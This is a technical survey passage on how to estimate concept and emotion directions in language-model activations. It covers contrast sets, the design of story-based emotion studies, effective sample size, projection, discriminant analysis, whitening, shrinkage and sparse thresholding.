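| Nothing | 10 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| General text | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Emotionally neutral stories | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stories about fear | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Mean over calm, sadness, gloom, anger and fear | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Mean over calm, joy, excitement, anger and fear | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.6 |

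With nothing subtracted, the vectors for calm and fear have a cosine of 0.96, although the two emotions are opposites here. Subtracting the mean of general text removes the common component but leaves story style, so the vector's cosine with the calm direction is only 0.43. The vectors in the last two rows both represent "calm relative to other emotions" and have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, but the first mainly reflects pleasantness and the second mainly reflects intensity.

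Subtracting an opposite can reduce the noise relative to the shift. If the opposite's shift from neutral is the exact reverse of the concept's, the measured shift doubles while the noise stays about the same. The ratio $r$ of noise variance to squared shift then drops to a quarter, and so does the number of examples needed. But few opposites are exact. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) defines the difference from the opposite and the difference from an absence of the concept as two separate vectors. The first equals the concept's shift from neutral minus the opposite's shift from neutral, so "love minus hate" contains both more love and less hate. This mixture affects steering. In a sentiment test in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), steering with positive minus negative had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones.

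An opposite also makes close matching possible. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair of stories, the model wrote a shared setup, then one story for each side. When they drew the two sides independently, with 128 stories each, two separately computed vectors typically had a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, which implies an $r$ of about 10 to 13. When they kept matched stories together, vectors from two halves of the data, with 500 pairs each, had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, implying an $r$ of about 3. Matching seems to have cut the number of stories needed to roughly a quarter.

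When the two sets of prompts are matched less closely, the difference of means also includes prompt artefacts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing as common differences between the two sets.

### The design of the emotion study

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made most of these choices explicitly in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They wanted a vector for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion. It wrote 1,200 stories per emotion (12 on each of 100 topics), or 205,200 in all. The prompt forbade the emotion's name and its direct synonyms so that the vectors could not simply represent the word.

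They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. They also projected out variation found in emotionally neutral text. The finished vectors responded most strongly to the parts of a story that convey the emotion, so the average over tokens includes many that carry little of it.

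The stories for every emotion used the same 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a person whose surprise party is cancelled. The appendix gives a single list of these topics and a prompt template with one slot for the topic and another for the emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the same design on Gemma 2 27B, with 12 stories for each of the 17,100 combinations of topic and emotion. Because every combination has the same number of stories, weighting stories equally gives the same vectors as weighting topics equally.

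To see what sharing the topics achieves, write the activation for story $k$ on topic $t$ with emotion $e$ as

$$a_{etk} = c + g_e + q_t + h_{et} + \varepsilon_{etk}.$$

Here $g_e$ is the effect of the emotion, $q_t$ the effect of the topic whatever the emotion, $h_{et}$ the extra effect of that topic in combination with that emotion, and $\varepsilon_{etk}$ the individual story's deviation. Averaging over the stories for one emotion and subtracting the mean over emotions gives

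$$\hat d_e = (g_e - \bar g) + (\bar h_e - \bar h) + (\bar\varepsilon_e - \bar\varepsilon),$$

where bars denote averages. The common component and the topic effects $q_t$ cancel exactly. Whatever a fence adds to every story about a fence is in both averages, so it cannot enter any emotion vector. The combination effects do not cancel. An angry story about an eviction notice may involve a lawyer, while a calm one may involve packing boxes.

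The result is relative to the other 170 emotions. Scherbakov and colleagues object that most emotions in such a set are negative, so a vector for calm largely measures positive against negative feeling instead of calm against anxiety, and its meaning changes with the set. The example above shows that this can happen, but how much it matters depends on the size and variety of the set. In Anthropic's study, replacing one emotion moves the baseline by 1/171 of the difference between the old and new emotions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applies the recipe to only six emotions, so the same change moves the baseline by a sixth of the difference. The vectors for fear from the two studies are therefore different quantities.

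With a small set, subtracting the mean also makes the vectors point away from each other on average. The centered vectors sum to zero, so if all $K$ have equal length, their average pairwise cosine must be $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.2 for six emotions and close to zero for 171.

A researcher who knows which contrast they want can avoid this problem by subtracting one emotion's vector from another's. For example, subtracting the vector for "anxious" from the vector for "calm" gives the direction from anxious to calm. Changing the contrast set doesn't affect this difference, because it adds the same vector to every emotion's estimate.

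### Why 1,200 stories count as fewer

The 1,200 stories for one emotion are not 1,200 independent examples, because the 12 on each topic share a premise and the model wrote them in batches. Let $V_{\text{topic}}$ be the total variance of the combination effects $h_{et}$ and $V_{\text{story}}$ the total variance of the individual deviations. Leaving aside the tiny amount of noise in the mean over emotions, the expected squared error of an emotion vector is

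$$\frac{V_{\text{topic}}}{100} + \frac{V_{\text{story}}}{1200}.$$

If each emotion had its own 100 topics, $V_{\text{topic}}$ would also include the variance of the ordinary topic effects $q_t$. Sharing the topics makes the first term smaller, but the divisor is still 100.

The effective sample size is the number of independent stories that would give the same error. Let $\rho$ be the share of the total variance that lies between topics, $V_{\text{topic}}/(V_{\text{topic}}+V_{\text{story}})$. With $J$ topics and $K$ stories on each, the effective sample size is

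$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{JK}{1+(K-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.3, the 1,200 stories are equivalent to 279 independent ones. Writing 12 more on each topic would raise this only to 304, and no number of extra stories on the same topics could raise it above 333. Writing the same number of new stories on 100 new topics, 12 per topic, would double it to 558. If each of the 1,200 stories had its own topic, they would be equivalent to 1,200 independent ones. New topics are always at least as useful as new stories on old ones, provided that every emotion gets the same new topics. A researcher can estimate $\rho$ from the activations by subtracting each topic's average across emotions, then comparing the variation between topics with the variation within them.

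This problem is worst in small designs. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used the same method for 23 emotions, with 5 stories on each of 25 topics per emotion. The topic term in its error is divided by 25, so it is four times as large as in Anthropic's design if the variances are similar. With a $\rho$ of 0.3, its 125 stories per emotion give as much information as 57 independent stories.

Error bars should also reflect the choice of topics. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, resampled individual stories to measure uncertainty in six Gemma 2 models. In the largest base model, the main axis of the emotion vectors accounted for 26.73% of their variance, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. That standard deviation measures the variation from drawing different stories, and drawing different topics could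 add more. Error bars would include this variation if one resampled the 100 topics and kept all the stories on each chosen topic, for every emotion.

Besides topics, Scherbakov and colleagues' stories can be grouped into five languages, ten genres and two generators (the models that wrote them). The researchers left out one group at a time and compared the vector from the remaining stories with the vector from the omitted group. Some omitted groups contain less than half the data, which by itself lowers the cosine, so the table also gives the cosine that an $r$ of 2.8 would produce if stories were the only source of noise.

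| Omitted group | Its stories per side | Cosine expected from story noise | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 200 | 0.99 | 0.95–0.96 |
| One genre | 100 | 0.98 | 0.91–0.92 |
| One generator | 500 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Differences between stories explain little of the disagreement. The gap is widest when the stories are split by generator. When the stories are split into random halves, the correction gives an estimated cosine of 0.999 between the full vector and the one that unlimited stories from the same two generators would produce. If the halves are the two generators instead, the same correction gives a cosine of 0.96 with the direction that many such generators would produce. This figure is rough because it relies on only two generators, but another thousand stories from the same two would barely change it.

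Even a study's main conclusions can depend on which model wrote the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) computed emotion vectors in two open models, Gemma and Apertus, using stories written by each. The first principal component of the vectors tracked human ratings of pleasantness for both sets of stories, with peak correlations of 0.72 to 0.83. The second component tracked ratings of intensity with correlations of up to 0.45 on the stories Gemma wrote, but only about 0.2 on those Apertus wrote. This happened in both models, which suggests that the stories caused the difference. A researcher with only the Apertus stories might have concluded that neither model represents emotional intensity along a main axis.

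## Can unwanted variation be projected out or down-weighted?

Even a vector from well-balanced averages contains some variation unrelated to the concept. If researchers can find the directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, they can remove those directions from the vector (projection) or give them less weight (discriminant analysis and whitening). Either approach can reduce noise and some artefacts, but it can also turn the vector away from the concept's direction.

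### Removing what varies in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues added a projection step to their emotion study because properties unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the model's activation along their vectors. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and computed the principal components of the activations. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They took enough of the top components to explain 50% of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector $v$:

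$$v' = (I - UU^\top)v.$$

The columns of $U$ are the components, each with length 1, so $UU^\top v$ is the part of $v$ that lies in the space they span.

The projection also changes the measurement of a new activation $a$ along the vector. Since $v' \cdot a = v \cdot (I - UU^\top)a$, using the cleaned vector is equivalent to removing the neutral components from every activation first, so the measurement no longer responds to the variation that dominates neutral text. Consistent with this, Sofroniew and colleagues observed that the projection removed some of the fluctuation from one token to the next. Their qualitative findings held with the raw vectors too, and they think the cleaned vectors probably still contain some confounds from the dataset.

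Several replications on open models use the projection but give little evidence of what it adds. *Reading Between The Lines* used 250 neutral stories. When new stories were scored with its cleaned vectors, the correct emotion ranked 3.9th out of 23 on average, but the paper compares this with the chance rank of 12, not with the rank from raw vectors. Van der Ben and colleagues used 40 neutral stories, which is very few for estimating components in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Gemotions* used 1,200 neutral dialogues with Gemma 4 31B. The latter two both found that the main axis of the cleaned vectors tracks pleasantness, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the projection from the effect of averaging.

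Hollowell compared emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B before and after removing components derived from 500 neutral dialogues. These components accounted for 18% of the vectors' total squared length. Removing them raised the correlation between the vectors' main axis and human ratings of pleasantness from 0.68 to 0.72, and the correlation between the second axis and ratings of intensity from 0.62 to 0.67. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in a test on 45 emotions, since the 95% interval for the pleasantness correlation after removal runs from 0.54 to 0.85. In the model's input embeddings, before any layer has run, the same step raised the pleasantness correlation from 0.38 to 0.48 but lowered the intensity correlation from 0.28 to 0.18.

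The cleaned vectors also responded to irrelevant tokens. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for the token with the highest activation along each vector. For 90 of the 171 emotions (53%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. In many cases, it was the digit in an anonymised name such as "NAME_1", in an emotional passage. Random directions peaked on irrelevant tokens more often, about 66% of the time.

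Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found a much larger benefit in two small Qwen2.5 models. They computed vectors for eight emotions from 7,417 labelled comments, and neutral components from 12,810 others. They measured how often a random comment with an emotion scored higher on that emotion's vector than a random comment without it, where chance is 0.5. Projecting out the neutral components raised this figure, averaged over layers and emotions, from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger one.

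The benefit was so large because a single direction dominated the activations. At the layers that Khan and colleagues selected, one component explained more than 99% of the variance in neutral text, so the 50% rule removed only that component. Variation in text length is a plausible cause. Language models often give the first token of a text an extremely large activation, which contributes less to the text's average as the text gets longer. Khan and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of each comment, including the first. Sofroniew and colleagues, like Hollowell, started averaging at the 50th token, which would avoid this problem and may explain why the projection mattered less in their studies.

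Khan and colleagues also tested the axis from negative to positive emotions. The projection raised the cosine between this axis and a sentiment direction derived from labelled tweets. The cosine rose from 0.08 to 0.72 in the smaller model and from 0.17 to 0.66 in the larger one. Steering along the cleaned axis changed the model's sentiment judgements more than steering along any of 50 random directions did, while steering along the raw axis did not.

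But classifiers that predicted sentiment from all eight emotion scores did no better with cleaned vectors. On tweets, accuracy went from 88.7% to 88.0% in the smaller model and from 90.7% to 90.1% in the larger one. Such a classifier can learn weights that cancel a component common to all eight scores, so removing it beforehand probably adds little. The projection helps more when a researcher uses one vector on its own, because there are no other scores to cancel the shared component.

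### What projection can cost

Suppose a share $s$ of the true direction's squared length lies in the removed subspace. The cleaned vector has no component there, so its cosine with the true direction cannot exceed $\sqrt{1-s}$, however many examples the researcher averages. This limit is 0.95 when $s$ is 10%, 0.87 when it is 25%, and 0.71 when it is 50%.

Such losses are possible because text without emotion can still vary along directions that are also part of emotion, such as urgency or warmth. If the 18% that Hollowell removed was all emotion, the cleaned vectors would typically have a cosine of at most 0.91 with the true directions, but if it was all confound, nothing useful was lost. We can't tell from the vectors alone which is closer to the truth.

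The number of directions the 50% rule removes also varies widely between models. It removed one direction in the Qwen models. If the variance were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the rule would remove 2,048 directions and, on average, half the squared length of any vector unrelated to the choice of components.

The benefit depends on how much noise the estimate contains. Take the running example, in which the ratio $r$ of noise variance to squared shift is 25, and suppose the removed components carry half of the noise variance. With $n$ pairs, the cosine between the cleaned vector and the limiting direction $\mu$ is then about

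$$\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{1-s+r/(2n)}}.$$

| Pairs | No projection | Projection, $s = 0$ | Projection, $s = 10\%$ | Projection, $s = 20\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

With 25 pairs, projection improves the estimate as long as it removes less than 19% of the squared length of $\mu$. With 400 pairs, the limit is about 3%, so noise reduction is a weak reason to use projection in a study with 1,200 stories per emotion.

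With that much data, the better reason for the projection is to remove a prompt artefact. But this works only if neutral text varies a lot along the artefact's direction. For example, components from neutral dialogues would probably miss the answer-letter artefact, because such dialogues contain no answer letters.

### Discriminant analysis as a graded projection

Projection gives each principal component a weight of 0 or 1. Linear discriminant analysis instead gives each direction a weight that depends on how much the activations vary along it. It finds the direction $w$ that best separates the two classes relative to the spread within each class.

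Let $\mu = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ be the difference between the class means, and $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance. Along $w$, the class means are $w \cdot \mu$ apart and the variance within a class is $w^\top \Sigma w$, so the quantity to maximise is

$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

Substituting $u = \Sigma^{1/2}w$ turns this into $(u \cdot \Sigma^{-1/2}\mu)^2 / \|u\|^2$, which is largest when $u$ points along $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mu$. Converting back to $w$ gives

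$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Multiplying $\mu$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides its component along each principal axis of $\Sigma$ by the variance on that axis, so an axis with ten times the variance of another gets a tenth of the weight.

Whitening leads to the same direction. It multiplies every activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which makes the within-class variance 1 in every direction. Scoring an activation with $w$ is the same as whitening both the activation and the difference of means and taking their dot product.

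Discriminant analysis and the difference of means give the same direction when $\mu$ lies along a principal axis of $\Sigma$, which is always the case if the within-class variance is equal in all directions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two directions also stay close if the ratio $\kappa$ of the largest variance to the smallest is not too large. By the Kantorovich inequality, their cosine is at least $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.8 for a ratio of 4 but only about 0.2 for a ratio of 100. Language models can have far larger ratios, as the dominant component in the Qwen models suggests, so the two directions may differ a great deal.

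### The direction that reads a concept and the direction that writes it

A small example puts numbers on the tilt that Marks and Tegmark described for logistic probes. Suppose activations have two coordinates and

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 1\\ 1 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The concept shifts the first coordinate by 1 and does not change the second. Both coordinates share a fluctuation with variance 1, perhaps from text length, and each also has independent noise with variance 0.1.

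The discriminant direction is proportional to $(1.1, -1)$. The classes are $1/\sqrt{1.1} = 0.95$ standard deviations apart along the difference of means and $\sqrt{1.1/0.21} = 2.29$ along the discriminant direction. If the activations are normally distributed, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it rises from 75% to 95%. The second coordinate by itself contains no information about the concept, but it measures the shared fluctuation, so subtracting it from the first coordinate cancels most of the noise.

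However, the discriminant direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.74 with the difference of means. It is the best direction for reading the concept from an activation, but it is not the direction in which the concept shifts activations. Steering along it would lower the second coordinate by 0.91 for every unit added to the first, although the concept has no effect on the second coordinate.

Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in 2014 for brain recordings, calling the reading direction a filter and the direction along which the signal appears a pattern. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. The filter is the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation, and the pattern is the best linear prediction of the activation from the concept. In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), Pahde and colleagues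 compute pattern-based concept vectors by regressing each coordinate of the activation on the concept label. When the label has only two values, the vector of slopes is exactly the difference of means.

Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the activations turns it into a pattern. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* used this conversion to find which areas of the brain contributed to a speech decoder's output. For the discriminant direction, the conversion gives back the difference of means. If $\pi$ is the share of examples with the concept, the covariance of all the activations together is $\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\mu\mu^\top$, and therefore

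$$\left(\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\mu\mu^\top\right)\Sigma^{-1}\mu = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right)\mu.$$

The factor in brackets on the right is a scalar, so the result points along $\mu$. In the example, multiplying $(1.1, -1)$ by $\Sigma$ gives $(0.21, 0)$.

The distinction also matters for removing a concept. *Shaping & Monitoring Models* notes that removing the filter removes only the information that one detector uses, while removing the pattern removes the linear information about the concept. In the example, removing the component along $(1.1, -1)$ leaves the classes 0.46 standard deviations apart along the remaining direction, so another detector could still find the concept. Removing the component along $(1, 0)$ instead makes the class means identical.

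For writing, then, the difference of means is the right quantity to estimate, provided that the label doesn't come with an artefact.

### Too few examples to invert the covariance

So far, we have assumed that $\Sigma$ is known exactly, but in practice a researcher has to estimate it, which is much harder than estimating a mean. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, as in the earlier Llama 2 example, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Subtracting the two class means from $n$ examples leaves at most $n-2$ independent deviations. With 256 examples per class, that is at most 510, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,586 orthogonal directions. Inverting the estimated matrix would require dividing by those zeros, so it has no inverse.

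A pseudo-inverse avoids the division by giving the zero-variance directions no weight, but this discards whatever part of the difference of means lies in them. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) reports an extreme case in a family of kernel-based discriminant methods. With equal numbers of examples per class, the pseudo-inverse removed exactly the subspace that held all the information distinguishing the classes. What remained was so arbitrary that changing the number of processor threads, which affects only rounding, could change the accuracy of some variants by 12 percentage points.

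Adding a tiny constant to every variance has the opposite effect, because directions with zero variance then get almost all the weight. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* shows that, as the constant shrinks, the result approaches the part of the difference of means that is perpendicular to every training example's deviation from its class mean. All the training examples in a class then get the same score, so the classes look perfectly separated even if new examples would overlap.

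Having more examples than dimensions does not immediately solve the problem. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many examples as dimensions. The estimated variances then range from about 0.09 to 2.9, so the inverse gives some directions 34 times the weight of others when all the weights should be equal. For $n$ examples of Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions with equal true variances, the cosine between the estimated and correct discriminant directions is about $\sqrt{1-d/n}$, even if the researcher knows $\mu$ exactly. With 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.71. In this case, the difference of means is already the correct direction without a covariance estimate.

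Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage makes the inverse usable by mixing the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a matrix that has equal variance in all directions:

$$\hat\Sigma_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\hat\Sigma + \gamma\tau I.$$

Here $\tau$ is the average estimated variance per dimension and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If $\tau$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, a direction with an estimated variance of 0 gets an adjusted variance of 0.5, and one with an estimated variance of 20 gets 10.5. The inverse exists, and it gives the first direction 21 times the weight of the second instead of infinitely more.

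The method chooses $\gamma$ from the data, without trying out different values. The best $\gamma$ for estimating the covariance is the expected squared error of $\hat\Sigma$ divided by its expected squared distance from $\tau I$, and the method estimates both from the sample. When $\hat\Sigma$ is mostly noise, $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the estimated direction is close to the difference of means. As the sample grows, $\gamma$ falls towards 0 and the estimated direction approaches the full discriminant direction. The $\gamma$ that minimises the error in the covariance may not minimise the error in the direction.

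Whether shrinkage improves classification depends on the model. Qu compared discriminant analysis using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage with logistic regression and with a nearest-centroid rule, which assigns each text to the class with the closest mean. With two classes, the nearest-centroid rule uses the difference of means. On embeddings from E5-Mistral, a text encoder built from a language model, shrinkage beat both alternatives in all 16 settings. On two other encoders, it generally did not. Based on tests specified in advance, Qu attributed the difference to the encoder and not to its number of dimensions. The advantage of shrinkage decreased as the number of examples per class grew.

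*Do Probing and Steering* used the same kind of shrinkage to compare reading and writing in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and sentiment, detection was best at or near $\gamma = 0.5$. A random example with the concept then scored higher than one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means.

But at $\gamma = 0.5$, the direction had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and it was a poor steering vector for truthfulness. It changed the model's preference for the true answer by 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did, at the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, it initially had 76% to 100% of the effect, but this fell to 22% to 54% when the texts used to estimate the direction matched those used for steering.

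These results are a reason to be cautious about steering with the discriminant direction. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) steers this way in its DynaSteer method, using $\hat\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ computed from examples of true and fallacious reasoning. If the aim is to move activations the way the concept does, multiplying by the inverse covariance can introduce an error that more data would not remove.

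### Whitening and spurious cues

Whitening can also make a classifier rely less on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the max-margin classifier. This is the linear classifier with the shortest weight vector that puts every training example on the correct side by at least a fixed margin. If the classes are linearly separable, logistic regression approaches this solution as its weight penalty goes to zero.

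Keeping a classifier's weight vector short favours high-variance features, because a small weight on such a feature is enough to change the score a lot. The squared length of the original weight vector is $\sum_k v_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance on principal axis $k$ before whitening and $v_k$ is the weight on that axis after whitening. Whitening the data first makes all the variances equal, which removes this bias.

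Holstege and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a core feature that always followed the label, apart from a little noise. A spurious cue had five times the scale of the core feature but matched the label in only 90% of training examples and half of test examples. Each example also had $q$ coordinates of pure noise.

With 1,000 training examples, ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the cue and used the noise coordinates to fit the exceptions. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect when $q$ was below 1,000 and stayed well above ordinary logistic regression's when $q$ was larger. This version of whitening used a nonlinear form of Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which corrects each estimated variance separately.

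Their theorem covers whitening without shrinkage when the number of noise coordinates $q$ exceeds the number of examples $n$. As $q$ and $n$ grow and $q/n$ approaches a constant above 1, the weights on the core feature and the cue converge to fixed values. With the simulation's settings, the core feature moves the score by 0.97 in either direction and the cue moves it by 0.02. In the difference of means, the cue's component is four times as large as the core feature's, so the cosine with the core direction is 0.24 if the noise coordinates are ignored.

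The proof also connects whitening to discriminant analysis. With balanced labels, the whitened classifier's weight vector is the difference of means multiplied by the pseudo-inverse of the covariance of all the examples. Because this covariance also includes the variation between the classes, the pseudo-inverse does not discard the difference of means.

Without shrinkage, whitening fails when $q/n$ is close to 1, because some noise directions then have an estimated variance close to zero and whitening greatly inflates them. The theorem implies that, in the simulation, the noise coordinates add a variance of about $0.0097/(q/n-1)$ to the score of a new example. The standard deviation of this noise is 0.10 when $q$ is twice $n$, which is harmless next to the 0.97 from the core feature, but it rises to 0.99 when $q$ is only 1% larger than $n$.

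On real data, whitening helped on two of three benchmarks. Holstege and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst-performing group, such as birds on an unusual background. Whitening raised this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, where the background is a cue for the type of bird. It also helped significantly on CelebA, where gender is a cue for hair colour. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, the only text benchmark, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate and the cue is a negation word. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and that the classifier may need it for the task.

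Whitening reduces the influence of a cue only if the cue varies enough within each class. In the simulation, the 10% of examples that broke the pattern gave the cue a large within-class variance. Many prompt artefacts hardly vary at all, such as an instruction that appears in every prompt with the concept. In the earlier example, an artefact half as long as the concept difference and perpendicular to it limited the difference of means to a cosine of 0.89. If the within-class variance is 1 along the concept and 10 along the artefact, discriminant analysis raises the cosine above 0.99. If the variance along the artefact is 0.1 instead, the artefact component of the estimated direction becomes five times as large as the concept component, and the cosine drops to 0.20. With fixed templates, the inverse covariance can therefore greatly increase an artefact's influence, so researchers should vary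 the wording within each class before using it.

Holstege and colleagues study classifiers, so their results do not carry over directly to steering. Multiplying the whitened weights by the covariance to get a writing direction would return the difference of means, with the cue still four times as large as the core feature. Steering with the whitened weights would mostly avoid the cue in this simulation, because the core feature and the cue are perpendicular and vary independently within each class. But in the two-coordinate example, where the noise is correlated and there is no artefact, steering with the whitened weights would turn the vector 42 degrees away from the concept.

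## Can one keep only the components that carry the concept?

Projection and whitening use the variation in activations to determine what to discount. A researcher can also use the estimate itself, keeping only the components that are large compared with their noise. This can remove most of the sampling noise, but only if the concept is concentrated in a few components.

### Why components need unequal treatment

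The simplest correction shrinks the whole vector. In the running example, where the ratio $r$ of noise variance to squared shift is 25, an estimate from 100 pairs has a squared length of about 125, of which 100 is shift and 25 is noise. Multiplying the estimate by 0.8 lowers the expected squared error from 25 to 20. But the estimate's cosine with the limiting direction $\mu$ stays at 0.89, because multiplying every component by the same positive number does not change a vector's direction.

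To turn the vector towards $\mu$, a correction has to shrink some components more than others. The multiplier that minimises the expected squared error in coordinate $j$ is $\mu_j^2/(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2/n)$, which is close to 1 where the shift is large compared with the noise and close to 0 where it is small. Researchers don't know $\mu_j$, so they have to judge from the data which coordinates are which. The usual yardstick is the t statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error:

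$$t_j = \frac{\hat d_j}{s_j/\sqrt n},$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the pair differences in coordinate $j$. Setting every coordinate with a small $|t_j|$ to zero is called hard thresholding.

The classical precedent comes from cancer research. Tibshirani, Hastie and colleagues (2002), in *Diagnosis of multiple cancer types by shrunken centroids of gene expression*, wanted to tell four childhood tumours apart by the activity of 2,308 genes, with only 63 training samples. They computed a t statistic for the gap between each tumour's average and the overall average in each gene, then moved every t statistic towards zero by a fixed amount $\Delta$, stopping at zero:

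$$t'_j = \mathrm{sign}(t_j)\,\max(|t_j| - \Delta,\ 0).$$

This is soft thresholding. Converting the results back to the original units gives a "shrunken centroid" for each tumour type, and a new sample is assigned to the type with the nearest centroid. They chose $\Delta$ by cross-validation, fitting on 90% of the samples and counting errors on the other 10%, ten times over. The best value was about 4.34, which left 43 genes. Using only these genes instead of all of them cut the errors on the 20 test samples from 5 to 0.

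A short list is not always the most accurate. On leukaemia data with 7,129 genes, cross-validation error was lowest with about 1,000 genes, but Tibshirani and colleagues chose a stricter cut to get a manageable list of 21.

### When a threshold helps and when it hurts

The running example has 4,096 coordinates, a shift of length 10 and a standard deviation of 0.78 in every coordinate. With 100 pairs, the standard error of each coordinate's estimate is 0.078. A researcher might drop every coordinate whose estimate is within three standard errors of zero.

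If 40 coordinates carry the signal equally, each shifts by 1.58, or 20 standard errors, and all 40 pass the threshold. About 11 of the other 4,056 also pass by chance. Setting the rest to zero removes nearly all of the noise, so the cosine rises from 0.89 to 0.995.

If all 4,096 coordinates carry the signal equally, each shifts by only two standard errors. About 650 pass the cut, mostly because their noise happened to add to the shift, and the cosine falls to 0.40. Even with 400 pairs, the cut still lowers the cosine from 0.97 to 0.90.

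| Coordinates that carry the signal | Shift in each, in standard errors | Cosine without a cut | Cosine with a cut at three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 0.995 |
| 400 | 6.4 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 1,024 | 4.0 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 4,096 | 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

Thresholding therefore needs a basis (a set of axes) in which the concept is sparse. Rotating the axes doesn't change the length of the shift or its angle to the estimate, but it can turn the case in the first row of the table into the case in the last. Layers read the residual stream through learned matrices, so concepts need not line up with the raw coordinates.

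The difference of means for refusal, the tendency to decline harmful requests, may be sparser in the raw coordinates than one would expect. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that a few coordinates account for a disproportionate share of its squared length. But some coordinates vary much more than others, and a noisy coordinate can have a large difference by chance, so this share should be read alongside the standard errors.

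*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) ranked the coordinates of refusal vectors by their estimated contribution to steering and zeroed the lowest. Most of the steering effect remained with up to about 85% of the coordinates zeroed in Gemma 2 2B, 88% in Qwen 3 8B and 96% in Llama 3.2 3B. Most of it also remained after zeroing a random 40% of the coordinates, although this leaves a vector whose cosine with the original is only about 0.77. Because steering still works with an error that large, it can't show whether removing coordinates has made the direction more accurate.

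### Sparse autoencoders as a basis

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For an activation $h$, its encoder computes coefficients called latents, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions $w_j$:

$$a(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h = \sum_j a_j(h)\,w_j + b_{\text{dec}} + \epsilon(h).$$

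The function $\sigma$ makes most latents zero and none negative, and $\epsilon$ is the reconstruction error. Training keeps both the error and the number of active latents small. The latents, often tens of thousands of them, far outnumber the coordinates, so each concept could in principle have its own direction. If it does, the concept is sparse in this basis even when it involves every raw coordinate.

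Averaging the second equation over each set of texts and subtracting gives

$$\hat d = \sum_j \Delta_j w_j + (\bar\epsilon_+ - \bar\epsilon_-),$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the difference in the average of latent $j$ between the two sets. The researcher can now test each $\Delta_j$ as before.

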